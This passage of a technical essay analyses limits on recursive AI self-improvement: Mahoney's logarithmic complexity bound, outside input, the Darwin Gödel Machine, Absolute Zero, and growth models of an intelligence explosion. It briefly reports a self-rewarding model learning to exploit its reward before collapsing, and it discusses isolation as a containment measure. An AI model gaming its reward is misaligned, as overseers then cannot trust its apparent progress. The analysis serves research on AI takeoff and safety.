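The bound limits K as a function of n, the number of the program, and the definitions don't fix how long an iteration takes. If a sequence produces the same number of successors every day, log2 n rises more and more slowly over time. If it instead produces one successor on the first day and doubles that number each day, n is about 2^d after d days, so log2 n rises by one each day and the limit on K rises almost linearly. The limit is still low, since after 30 days the sequence has passed a billion iterations and the bound allows K to exceed the seed's by only about 40 bits, plus a constant.

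In theory, if the first iteration takes a day, the second half a day, the third a quarter, and so on, infinitely many fit into two days, and the bound then sets no limit. No real machine can do this, because each iteration takes at least one step and a step takes some minimum time. In the opposite case, when each iteration takes twice as long as the last, n itself grows only like the logarithm of the time elapsed. Program number 60 appears after 18 billion years, and log2 60 is less than six.

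Yampolskiy leaves open whether a self-improving system would take seconds or years to approach the physical limits of computation. Mahoney's result doesn't help answer this, because the bound is the same however quickly a system moves through a given sequence of programs.

The iteration number n is also not a fixed property of a program. Replacing i+1 with 2*i in the Python example makes each program print a successor with twice its own serial number. The serial numbers then run 1, 2, 4, 8, and the 31st is 1,073,741,824, which the original sequence reaches only after more than a billion iterations. The two programs with this number behave identically on ordinary inputs. Yet, leaving out constants, the bound allows the one in the original sequence 39.8 bits more than its seed and the one in the new sequence only 9.6.

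There is no contradiction, because the serial numbers in the new sequence are all powers of two, which have short descriptions. The merged sequence skips the programs in between, including the most complex ones. One can also make n larger by inserting many tiny improvements between P1 and P2. How much a program gains per iteration therefore depends partly on how one chooses to divide the work into iterations.

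### What the seed contributes

The notation O(log n) leaves out the first term of the bound, K(P1). Yampolskiy warns, in a passage on the efficiency of algorithms, that this notation can hide constant factors large enough to matter in practice. Here the constant is added rather than multiplied, but it can still be much larger than the rest of the bound. Ignoring the other constants, the millionth program can add 28.6 bits to a seed of 10^7 bits, or about 0.0003 per cent.

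Nobody knows how large a seed has to be. Yampolskiy suggests that if the smallest workable seed is very small, someone might find it by brute force. There are about 2 × 10^15 programs of up to 50 bits, which is a feasible number to try if each runs only briefly, but there are more than 10^300 programs of up to 1,000 bits, which is too many to try.

The bound doesn't determine how capable a program can become when its K is only a few dozen bits above K(P1). If the seed can compute the goal, as Mahoney's message of September 2008 required, we can bound the information that the best possible program needs at any one deadline. Suppose the seed's successor is chosen by running every program of up to t bits for t steps, scoring the outputs with G, and keeping the program that scores highest. A machine can't read more than t bits in t steps, so longer programs have no advantage, and no program of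 any size can beat this successor at deadline t. The seed, t and a few lines of code determine the successor completely, so its K is at most K(P1) + K(t) plus a constant. For a deadline of 10^12 steps, K(t) is at most about 50 bits, again up to a constant.

So the seed's information, with very little added, is enough for the best possible performance at that deadline. The obstacle is the search, which already takes more than 10^32 steps when t is 100. This is consistent with the earlier point about facts that the seed lacks, because if the goal is to compress a particular text, the seed can compute the score only if it contains the text or can generate it.

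Krajíček's paper has a related result that does not depend on a single deadline. For any fixed logical proof system, one search program is as fast as any other, up to a polynomial slowdown. The program is short. In round i, it runs the first i programs on a list of all programs for i steps each, and it stops when one of them produces a valid proof. A seed with very few bits can therefore be so close to optimal that no successor could improve its speed by more than a polynomial.

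The polynomial also has a hidden constant. If the best program for the job is 1,000 bits long, it is around number 2^1000 on the list, and the universal search doesn't start running it until that round. A seed that already contains those 1,000 bits can run the program immediately.

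## The ban on outside input

A seed that lacks those 1,000 bits could also get them from an outside source, but Mahoney's model allows no outside input to the sequence once P1 is fixed.

In his September message to Denis, Mahoney sorted some familiar processes by this rule:

| Might count as self-improvement | Would not count |
|---|---|
| Gathering knowledge about how to gather and use knowledge | Machine learning |
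| Books on how to write books | Human education |
| Computer-aided software engineering | Evolution |
| Computer-aided design of faster computers | Development of language and culture |
| Genetic engineering of humans for larger brains | Economic development |

He gave two reasons for the division. First, the agents that carry out the improvement must know the goal, compute it, and test themselves or their offspring, using only information available at the start. Second, the agents in the right-hand column have different goals from the system they belong to. A teacher has different aims from a student. Evolution favours competitive fitness, while animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive. An economy tends towards an organisation that can support a large population, while the people in it want money.

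The two reasons sometimes conflict. Someone who writes a book on writing has read other books and seen how readers respond, and chip designers measure test chips. Both use information they did not have at the start, yet they are in the left-hand column. AlphaZero is an example of machine learning, but it learned from the rules of its games alone.

The answer also depends on what counts as part of the seed. A lesson is outside input if the seed is a single student, but if the seed is a whole society with its libraries, the lesson only moves information from one part of it to another.

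### Can a parent set hard enough tests?

Under the ban, a parent has to test its own children. In June Mahoney worried that nobody has proved that any problem with easily checked solutions is hard, and that even hard problems have easy cases. In a September message he went further, arguing that a parent can't just assume that factoring or subset-sum is hard in general. It needs a proof that the puzzles it sets remain hard for solvers at any level of intelligence.

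In subset-sum puzzles, a cleverer child may know subtler shortcuts than spotting a pair such as −1 and 1. In {−7, 10, 12, 15, 23}, for example, the only negative number is too small to cancel any of the others, so no numbers add up to zero. A parent that misses this will mistake a trivial puzzle for a hard one. Mahoney concluded that agents must get smarter to set puzzles without shortcuts, but a contest in solving puzzles does not select for that skill.

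Factoring is less vulnerable to this objection. The parent can choose two random 1,000-digit primes and multiply them, so it knows the factors without having to find them. Nobody has proved that such numbers are hard to factor, but the test can still be useful if it distinguishes the child from the parent. A child that finds a fast method has become better at factoring, though the test can't show that it has become more intelligent in general.

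In June Mahoney had also considered broader tests, such as winning an election or producing a blockbuster film. These rely on the judgement of many voters or film-goers, who are collectively more intelligent than any individual. He asked how anybody could test for an intelligence greater than all of humanity's. He saw a related problem in a measure by Legg and Hutter, which scores an agent by its rewards in randomly generated environments. The measure extends beyond human level, but we don't know which environments are useful. Mahoney thought that to know this, somebody would have to be equally intelligent or have a step-by-step method for becoming so. The second possibility weakens his objection considerably, because a self-improving program is supposed to be such a method.

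### The bound with input

Dropping the ban requires only one change to the proof of the logarithmic bound. Suppose program Pi receives a string xi while it writes Pi+1. To reproduce Pn, the program D now needs a record of x1, x2, ..., xn−1, and has to supply each string at the right pass through its loop. So

K(Pn) ≤ K(P1) + K(n) + I + c,

where I is the number of bits needed to describe the whole record to somebody who already has the seed and n.

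If every program receives m bits, the record has m(n − 1) bits. The record needs no extra bits to mark where each string ends, because D can cut it into equal pieces. The limit therefore rises by about mn bits, leaving out the logarithmic term. With one bit per iteration, the millionth program can exceed the seed by about a million bits plus a constant, compared with 28.6 bits plus a constant without input.

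Input that the seed could have computed adds almost nothing to I. For example, the first million digits of π add only a few bits, because a short program prints them. Questions sent to an outside source add nothing. If a program sends a design to an outside tester, D can recompute the design by running the program again, so the record needs only the tester's reply. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" adds at most one bit, however elaborate the design or expensive the test. An outside judge who picks the best of 1,024 children adds at most ten bits.

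McCabe ended his message of 24 June 2008 by remarking that the input to any real device is hugely complex anyway, "so the whole issue is moot". He is right that the logarithmic limit has no practical effect on a machine connected to the internet. A connection that carries a million bits a second delivers up to 8.6 × 10^10 bits a day, while a billion iterations without input allow a gain of only about 40 bits plus a constant.

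One can reply that the bound with input still applies to such a machine. The bound implies that anything the machine knows that nobody could work out from its seed must have come through its connections to the world, rather than from rewriting its own code.

This also helps with the question, which Yampolskiy leaves open, of whether a system can improve itself in isolation. He raises it partly because researchers might use isolation as a safety measure. The bound implies that perfect isolation would stop a system from learning facts its seed lacks, but not from becoming faster or working out more consequences of the information it already has.

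### Borderline cases

For the bound, anything that cannot be reproduced from the seed and n counts as outside input. This definition settles most of the doubtful cases, though the results don't always match Mahoney's lists.

Random bits are outside input, and each coin toss can add one bit. In the models Mahoney tried in June, the parent makes random changes to a copy of itself, which violates his later requirement that Pi(−1) always be the same program. An easy fix is to include a pseudorandom generator and its key in the seed, so that every "random" change follows from the seed and n.

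If the year is known, reading a clock to the nearest second supplies at most 25 bits of information. Later readings add almost nothing if the machine runs at a steady pace, because the program could have counted its own steps. The time limit t is also an input, but a program receives it only when working on its goal, not when writing its successor, so t never affects the sequence.

A proof checker is a fixed program that tests whether each line of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier lines. The seed could contain a copy of the checker, so the checker's results add at most a constant amount of information, even if it runs on another machine. Mahoney included mechanically checked theorems among his possible tests. But if a person chooses during the run which theorems to attempt, each choice is input.

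A code interpreter works the same way, provided the programs it runs are deterministic and cannot access a network or a clock. If somebody installs a new version of the interpreter halfway through, the changes count as input.

Self-play under fixed rules also takes no outside input. The seed contains the rules and the learning algorithm, and the opponent is a copy of the player, so anyone with the seed could recompute every game. They could not recompute games with random moves unless a pseudorandom generator produced those moves.

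Extra hardware adds speed and memory but hardly any information. Mahoney's formal model doesn't account for extra hardware, because the machine L is fixed and time is counted in steps. A faster computer runs more steps per second but leaves every P(t) unchanged. Designing faster computers therefore doesn't count as an improvement in the model, although Mahoney lists it as a possible example.

Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory as recursive self-improvement, because the system performs better but does not become better at improving itself. He would count engineering a faster type of memory. The new design adds almost no information in Mahoney's sense if the system derives it from physics already in its seed, but if the system has to run experiments, the results are outside input.

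### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system in which AI coding agents rewrite their own code. An agent consists of a language model, which never changes, and the surrounding code that gives the model tools and instructions. The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
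2. The parent studies logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on the benchmark and archives it if it can still edit code.

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repair jobs on real software, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent had scored higher, 38.0 per cent, on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run. This is probably a selection effect, since the best of many agents on a small, noisy test is likely to have been lucky or to suit those particular tasks.

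Self-modification did make a difference. In a comparison run, the first agent wrote all the changes, so it did not benefit from improvements to the other agents. Scores rose early on, but the gains soon tapered off.

By Mahoney's criterion this is still not recursive self-improvement, because an outside benchmark, rather than the parent, determines the child's fitness. The agents also cannot change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The changes are deliberate rather than random, but selection is external, as in the genetic algorithms that Mahoney had ruled out in June. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, make the modification procedure itself editable.

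How much information the system receives depends on what one counts as the seed. If the benchmark counts as outside input, each agent gets at most 200 pass-or-fail results, so 80 agents get at most 16,000 bits, and the logs contain more information. But the benchmark, the test programs and the language model were all fixed before the run. If they are part of the seed, the remaining input is mainly the random choice of parents and the random sampling of the model's words. If a pseudorandom generator in the seed supplied all this randomness, K for the last agent could exceed K for the seed by only about 12 bits plus a constant, while the score on SWE-bench went from 20 to 50 per cent. The seed would be enormous, because it would include everything the language model had learned from human text.

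Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first agent then scored 19.0 per cent, slightly less than before, but the best agent scored 59.5 per cent. A new language model brings in far more information than 80 rounds of test results, but the first agent could not use it.

### Absolute Zero

Mahoney's other idea was an agent that makes up its own puzzles. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train a language model in this way. A single model both sets and solves tasks about short Python programs, each with an input and the resulting output. The solver has to do one of three things:

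- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that gives the stated output;
- write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers. Finding an input can be the kind of problem Mahoney wanted, hard to solve and easy to check. For instance, if the program multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, finding the input means factoring the output.

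The model also earns a reward for setting good tasks. It attempts each task several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the reward is 0. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. A task it solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875.

This partly answers Mahoney's complaint that a contest between solvers does not reward skill in setting puzzles. The system needs no proof that a task is hard, because it measures how hard the task is for the current model. But it gives no reward for a task that the model always fails, even if a slightly better model would learn from it.

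Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with seven billion parameters, raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training tasks were about code. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with three billion parameters, 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with fourteen billion.

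The "zero" in the name refers only to the training tasks. The table lists what each system gets from its makers and from the world.

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the run | Language models, the first agent's code, benchmark tasks and tests, rules for the archive | A pretrained language model, the Python interpreter, instructions for three kinds of task, the reward formula, one example program that returns its input |
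| Arrives during the run | Random choices, and test results if the benchmark is not part of the seed | Random choices, and Python's results if the interpreter is not part of the seed |
| What changes | The code around the language model | The language model itself |
| What decides success | The benchmark | The interpreter and the reward formula |

Zhao and colleagues run every proposed program twice and reject it if the results differ. They also block certain Python packages that could harm the system. These rules are meant for simplicity and safety, but as a side effect they keep the interpreter almost closed in Mahoney's sense. Apart from random choices, Absolute Zero therefore comes close to meeting his ban on outside input, if one accepts a seed full of human knowledge. It does not meet his demand that the agent do its own testing, because people wrote the reward formula and the model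 can't change it.

Later experiments suggest that such loops meet other limits long before the logarithmic one matters. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) uses an interpreter for a small string-editing language as the only judge. Training helped the model, but when both versions had many attempts at each problem, the untrained model overtook the trained one in every training run. The paper concludes that training made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach but did not bring new ones within reach.

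*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) bears more directly on Mahoney's worry about tests. It uses puzzles in which the solver has to distinguish knights, who always tell the truth, from knaves, who always lie. A model with four billion parameters taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people, but struggled to progress to puzzles with six to eight people without the correct answers. The obstacle was that the model could not judge its own attempts well enough. It was not information content, because a program of a few lines can try all 256 possible answers to an eight-person puzzle. Larger models came closer to their results with correct answers, so the limit may move as models grow.

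Setting the tasks can also be a bottleneck. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) measures the epiplexity of tasks generated as in Absolute Zero. In its preliminary experiments, stronger models generally set tasks from which a solver could learn more. But the paper warns that strengthening only the setter may reduce what the solver can learn, so the setter and solver have to improve together.

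### Models trained only on their own output

A model gets even less outside input when it learns from its own output with no interpreter or benchmark to judge it. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a model rewards itself for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model improves at first, but with prolonged training it learns to exploit the reward, and its performance suddenly collapses.

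Hector Zenil and two colleagues analyse the simplest case mathematically in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Let Q be the probability distribution of a model's outputs, and train a successor R to predict them. The successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q and D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. Only the second term depends on R, and it is zero exactly when R equals Q. A perfectly trained successor is therefore a copy of its parent, with no lasting lead over it. With finite samples the successor does differ, but through chance. If each generation learns only from N samples of the last, a standard measure of diversity falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average, as rare outputs drop out by accident.

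*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) makes a related argument that a closed loop can't add information. Its remedy includes a phase that selects outside data for the model to learn from.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites Zenil for the view that unlimited improvement requires either a stream of outside signal that never dwindles to nothing or a method of building explicit models of the world. In the current version of his paper, Zenil calls the first requirement too strong. Suppose that in generation t = 0, 1, 2, ... a fraction a of the training distribution comes from the real world and the rest from the current model. Each generation then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a. If a is 1/(t + 2), only a thousandth of the original error is left after 999 generations, even though the fraction shrinks towards zero. If a is 1/(t + 2)², the outside data fade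 too quickly, and half of the error is never removed.

These results concern the fraction of data that comes from outside, whereas Mahoney's bound with input depends on the number of input bits. In one of the paper's examples, generation t uses (t + 2)² samples, of which a fraction 1/(t + 2) comes from outside. The fraction approaches zero, but the number of outside samples rises by one each generation, so the total over n generations grows roughly like n²/2. The bound then allows information content to grow just as fast.

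Zenil's assumptions differ from Mahoney's in other ways. In Zenil's model, successors are trained to imitate their parents, while a parent in Mahoney's model can output any program. Zenil also allows random sampling, which Mahoney's definitions exclude. Most importantly, the two disagree about what makes a loop closed. Zenil counts a proof checker, the rules of chess or the measured speed of a program as an independent check, so for him a system that uses one is open, even if it generates all its own data. Under Mahoney's bound, a fixed checker is part of the seed, so the system is closed. Both can be right, because a checker adds almost no information but can distinguish a better successor from one that is merely different, which imitation alone can't do.

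*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) uses the logarithmic bound to set a requirement for open-ended intelligence. A fixed program given only the step number n needs at most about 2 log2 n bits to specify n. The paper therefore requires the complexity of a system's history to eventually exceed this amount, so that no such program can reproduce it. New information from the environment may arrive irregularly, with long gaps, as long as its long-run average per step stays above zero.

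That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. If one random bit arrives at each of steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the average per step falls to zero, but the history still contains about √n random bits after n steps. Beyond n = 256, √n is larger than 2 log2 n and the gap keeps growing, so a system can exceed the logarithmic limit even if its input becomes ever rarer.

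## Other models of self-improvement and the assumptions that separate them

Mahoney's logarithm is an upper bound on the information content of the nth program. Most other models of self-improvement are meant as forecasts. They track a quantity closer to ability and assume a rule for how much each generation adds to it. Their results range from growth that soon stalls to growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, mostly because they assume different rules.

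### Proportional gains

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into an induction. AI1 is the first machine more intelligent than any human, AI0 is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If every AIn can create an AIn+1 that exceeds it by at least δ, intelligence eventually passes any level. Defining δ as a ratio ensures that the steps add up to a substantial increase. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point.

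The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption and lists ways it might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent increase in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after. If the gains keep halving, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

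Returns can diminish without reaching a ceiling, though. In the four-line Python program that prints i × t, the successors raise the score by 100 per cent, then 50, then 33, then 25. These percentages shrink towards zero, but the multiplier grows without bound. Whether there is a ceiling therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink, and the proportionality thesis assumes that they don't shrink at all. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects growth assumptions of this kind as scientifically implausible.

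Chalmers also concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Rescaling a measure keeps systems in the same order, but Kolmogorov complexity (K) can order them differently, because a better successor can have a lower K. K is therefore not a rescaled measure of intelligence, and Chalmers and Mahoney are not describing the same growth on different scales.

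The argument requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a correlation between that capacity and something people care about, but it doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Mahoney's definitions require neither the self-amplifying capacity nor the correlation.

Chalmers keeps speed separate from intelligence, whereas in Mahoney's model a successor can improve just by finishing sooner. If each generation needs two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and runs twice as fast, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on in external time, and infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers expects the laws of physics to limit the speedup well before then.

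### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats proportionality as an open question. He asks what return a system gets when it invests its thinking in thinking better, and compares this return to k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

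His scenario for k below 1, the "intelligence fizzle", assumes that cognitive work w brings a return of log(w), because most search spaces are exponentially large and each further gain in performance multiplies the work required. In guessing a key, for example, each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so w attempts cover only keys of about log2 w bits. Reinvesting the return gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence is 6.908, 6.915, 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

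This formula adds only the latest return to the original investment. If the system instead adds every return to the investment, growth does not stop. Over a thousand rounds, the total rises from 1,000 to about 9,400, but the return per round rises only from 6.9 to 9.1, so growth is slightly faster than linear and far from explosive.

Yampolskiy discusses this scenario alongside Mahoney's bound, but Mahoney derived his logarithm from program length. The fizzle scenario instead makes an assumption about how hard problems are, namely that the gain from each round grows as the logarithm of the work put into it.

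The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But better software can produce much larger gains. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power. Human evolution also does not seem to have taken exponentially longer for each advance. He concludes that no single law covers all these cases.

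The chess example also shows that whether growth is linear or exponential depends on the scale. In the standard Elo formula, 400 more points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds.

At the other extreme, Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles with every 18 months of researchers' time, and that the researchers themselves run on the computers. The doublings then take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. If y is the researchers' subjective time, then y′ = e^y, so progress makes further progress exponentially faster, and the solution y = −log(c − t) goes to infinity as t reaches c. He does not offer this as a quantitative forecast. If y is instead a measure of progress that makes further progress exponentially slower, only the sign of the exponent changes,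 and the solution of y′ = e^(−y) is y = log(t + c), which is logarithmic growth.

Exponential growth lies between the two. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) argues that individual people can learn only so much, but that science and technology as a whole have improved themselves along an exponential trend. In Hall's view, a machine with human-level intelligence could do the same by emulating a scientific community. Yudkowsky, by contrast, suspects that in many fields exponentially growing investment now yields a roughly constant amount of progress each year. Either way, scientific progress depends on experiments, which provide the kind of outside input that Mahoney's model excludes.

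### Growth equations on the SL4 list

In February 2009, five months after Mahoney announced his draft on the SL4 mailing list, Hines posted six equations there in *simplistic models of capability growth* (Hines, 2009). He wanted people who argued about self-improvement to say which model they had in mind. In the table, c is capability, c′ is its rate of growth, e is the effort of a human engineer, and a and b are constants. The last column assumes constant effort.

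| Model | Equation | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | c′ = a·e | Linear |
| System alone | c′ = b·c | Exponential |
| System with diminishing returns | c′ = b/c | Like the square root of time |
| Engineer and system together | c′ = a·e + b·c | Roughly linear, then exponential |
| Threshold | c′ = a·e, plus b·c once c passes a threshold | Linear, then exponential |
| System with a part it cannot change | See below | Exponential, then levelling off |

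Hines thought that most rhetoric about artificial general intelligence relied on the threshold model. Without an engineer, a system below the threshold never improves, so whether it improves depends entirely on the size of the seed. The engineer's effort is an outside input of labour rather than information.

In the last model, every cycle of work has to pass through two parts, one that the system can rewrite, with speed m, and one that it can't, with speed f. The time per cycle is 1/m + 1/f, so the capability of the whole is

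c = 1/(1/m + 1/f).

The rewritable part improves in proportion to this capability, so m′ = b·c. Take f = 100 and b = 1, and let m start at 1. Integrating the equation gives

ln m + (m − 1)/100 = t,

which one can solve numerically for m at any time t. The table compares the result with two of the simpler models, both with b = 1 and a starting capability of 1.

| t | System alone | Diminishing returns | Rewritable part, m | Whole system, c |
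|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.3 | 72.6 | 42.0 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 4.6 | 401 | 80.1 |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 6.4 | 1,285 | 92.8 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 14.2 | 9,090 | 98.9 |

Up to t = 2, the two-part system's growth is hard to distinguish from exponential growth. Later, the rewritable part keeps gaining almost 100 per unit of time indefinitely, but the whole system never exceeds 100. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar structure, since its agents rewrite the code around a language model but cannot change the model itself.

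### A search through a finite set

Wang treats self-improvement as a search for the best program in a finite set. Each program has its own fixed probabilities of generating the others. The system starts with one program, which generates a candidate. If the candidate has a better score, it replaces the current program. Otherwise, the current program generates another candidate. The probabilities for each step depend only on the current program, so the process is a Markov chain.

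A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program, so lower is better. This looks circular, because the number of steps depends on which candidates the system accepts, and that depends on the scores. Wang avoids the circle by working outwards from the best program. An example with four programs shows how:

| Program | Generates p1 | Generates p2 | Generates p3 | Generates p4 | Score |
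|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 (best) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| p2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.33 |
| p3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.67 |
| p4 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.06 |

The best program, p1, gets a score of 0. If the others may hand over only to p1, then p2 needs 4/3 attempts on average, p3 needs 4, and p4 never succeeds. Since p2 needs the fewest attempts, its score becomes 4/3.

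Now p3 and p4 may also hand over to p2. For p3, half of all attempts produce p1 or p2, so it waits two steps on average. It is then equally likely to have reached p1, with no steps left, or p2, with 4/3 left. The total is 2 + 2/3, or 2.67. For p4, the average wait for p2 is 1/0.58 = 1.72 steps, and adding 4/3 gives 3.06. Wang proves that this procedure always adds programs in order of score, with ties allowed, so later additions never change earlier scores.

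The example also shows the benefit of letting the searcher change. If p3 did all the searching, it would need four attempts on average, but because it can hand over to p2, the search takes only 2.67.

The benefit is far greater in large sets. Wang simulated ten random sets of n programs for each power of two from 2 to 2^20. The starting program generated all programs in the set with equal probability, while every other program drew from a random subset of 10 to 100 programs. The expected number of steps to the best program rose roughly linearly with log2 n, and a linear fit explained 98.3 per cent of the variation. A blind search that always drew from the whole set would need n attempts on average, or about a million for the largest sets. The system found the best program in all 100 runs on one set of that size.

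A rough count suggests why the growth is logarithmic. The subsets contain 55 programs on average, so about 55 programs can generate any given program. About 55 can therefore reach the best program in one handover, about 3,000 in two, about 166,000 in three, and nearly all of the million in four. Making the set 55 times larger adds only one handover, and the number of attempts per handover depends on the size of the subsets rather than on n.

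In Wang's system, n is the number of programs to choose from, and the number of steps it takes to find the best one is proportional to log n. Search is therefore fast, because the number of programs the system can search grows exponentially with the number of steps. In Mahoney's result, n is the number of steps already taken, and the logarithm limits how much information they have added. Both logarithms arise because it takes about log2 n bits to pick out one item among n. For example, Wang's system can find the 20-bit address of the best program among a million in a number of steps proportional to 20. After a million steps, Mahoney's sequence has gained little more than the 20 bits needed to number its latest program.

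Computing the scores requires knowing the best program from the start, and Wang acknowledges that it takes longer than trying every program in turn. The simulations therefore show how fast self-improvement would be if a system could already judge perfectly which programs lead to better ones. Mahoney could not see how to supply a similar ability when he asked how a parent could test a child more intelligent than itself. Wang suggests evaluating programs on design tasks, but leaves open how the system would behave if the scores were noisy or biased.

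### Feedback in current AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a process that has already begun, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, and capability, C. Efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to a given level. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks.

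Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. Existing algorithms also make further improvements easier or harder to find, whoever looks for them. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by one per cent. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add up the loops:

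total elasticity = (effect of A on its own improvement) + (effect of C on the improvement of A) × (effect of A on C).

If A doubles while human labour and computing power stay constant, a total elasticity of 0.8 makes improvements arrive 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as fast. That is less than double, so the percentage growth rate falls. With an elasticity of 1.2, improvements arrive 2.30 times as fast and the growth rate rises, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration. With an elasticity of exactly 1, growth is exponential.

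The paper describes growth with an elasticity below 1 as "fizzling out", but A can still increase without limit. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, A grows like the square of time. In the equations that Hines posted, the system alone has an elasticity of 1, and the system with diminishing returns has an elasticity of −1, which still makes A grow like the square root of time. Logarithmic growth would require an elasticity that falls without limit.

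To estimate the actual strength of the feedback, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three factors, which has to exceed 1:

- **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this factor to 1.
- **Response of capability to efficiency.** Data on models and their training compute give about 6.5.
- **Response of research effort to capability.** This has to exceed 1/6.5, so one more ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

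Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The paper spreads this gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, or about 9 per cent per point. The product of the three factors is then just under 0.6. Since the fourfold figure is very likely too high, the paper concludes that the feedback has not yet been strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself.

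This is weak evidence about the present, because 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. The first factor is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year and algorithms do not keep pace, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

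Other estimates treat acceleration as more likely. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a probability of about 60 per cent that software progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, after AI has automated AI research. Its measure of the feedback also has a threshold of 1, and its estimates of that measure range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The value could still be below the threshold today, since automation would strengthen the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and points out that a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress is possible without crossing it.

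An acceleration could also be temporary. If AI improves only one of two processes that training requires, and the compute they use adds up, then 1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2. This formula also describes Hines's two-part system and produces the same early surge and later levelling off. Or AI might improve quickly at optimising algorithms while its broader abilities lag behind. Chalmers had the same concern when he required a correlation between the capacity that amplifies itself and the capacities people care about.

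The economic model differs from Mahoney's most clearly in allowing outside input. Cunningham and colleagues hold human labour and computing power constant, but people keep working and results keep coming in from the outside world, so the logarithmic bound does not apply. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) comes closer to Mahoney's ban on outside input. It calls AI research by agents self-sustaining if, without human input, each generation's improvement to the next is larger than the one before. The Python program that prints i × t fails this test because every successor adds the same amount, t, while the version that prints 2^i × t passes. The logarithmic bound holds for both programs.

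### The models compared

| Model | What it measures | What feeds the process | Assumption behind the curve | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
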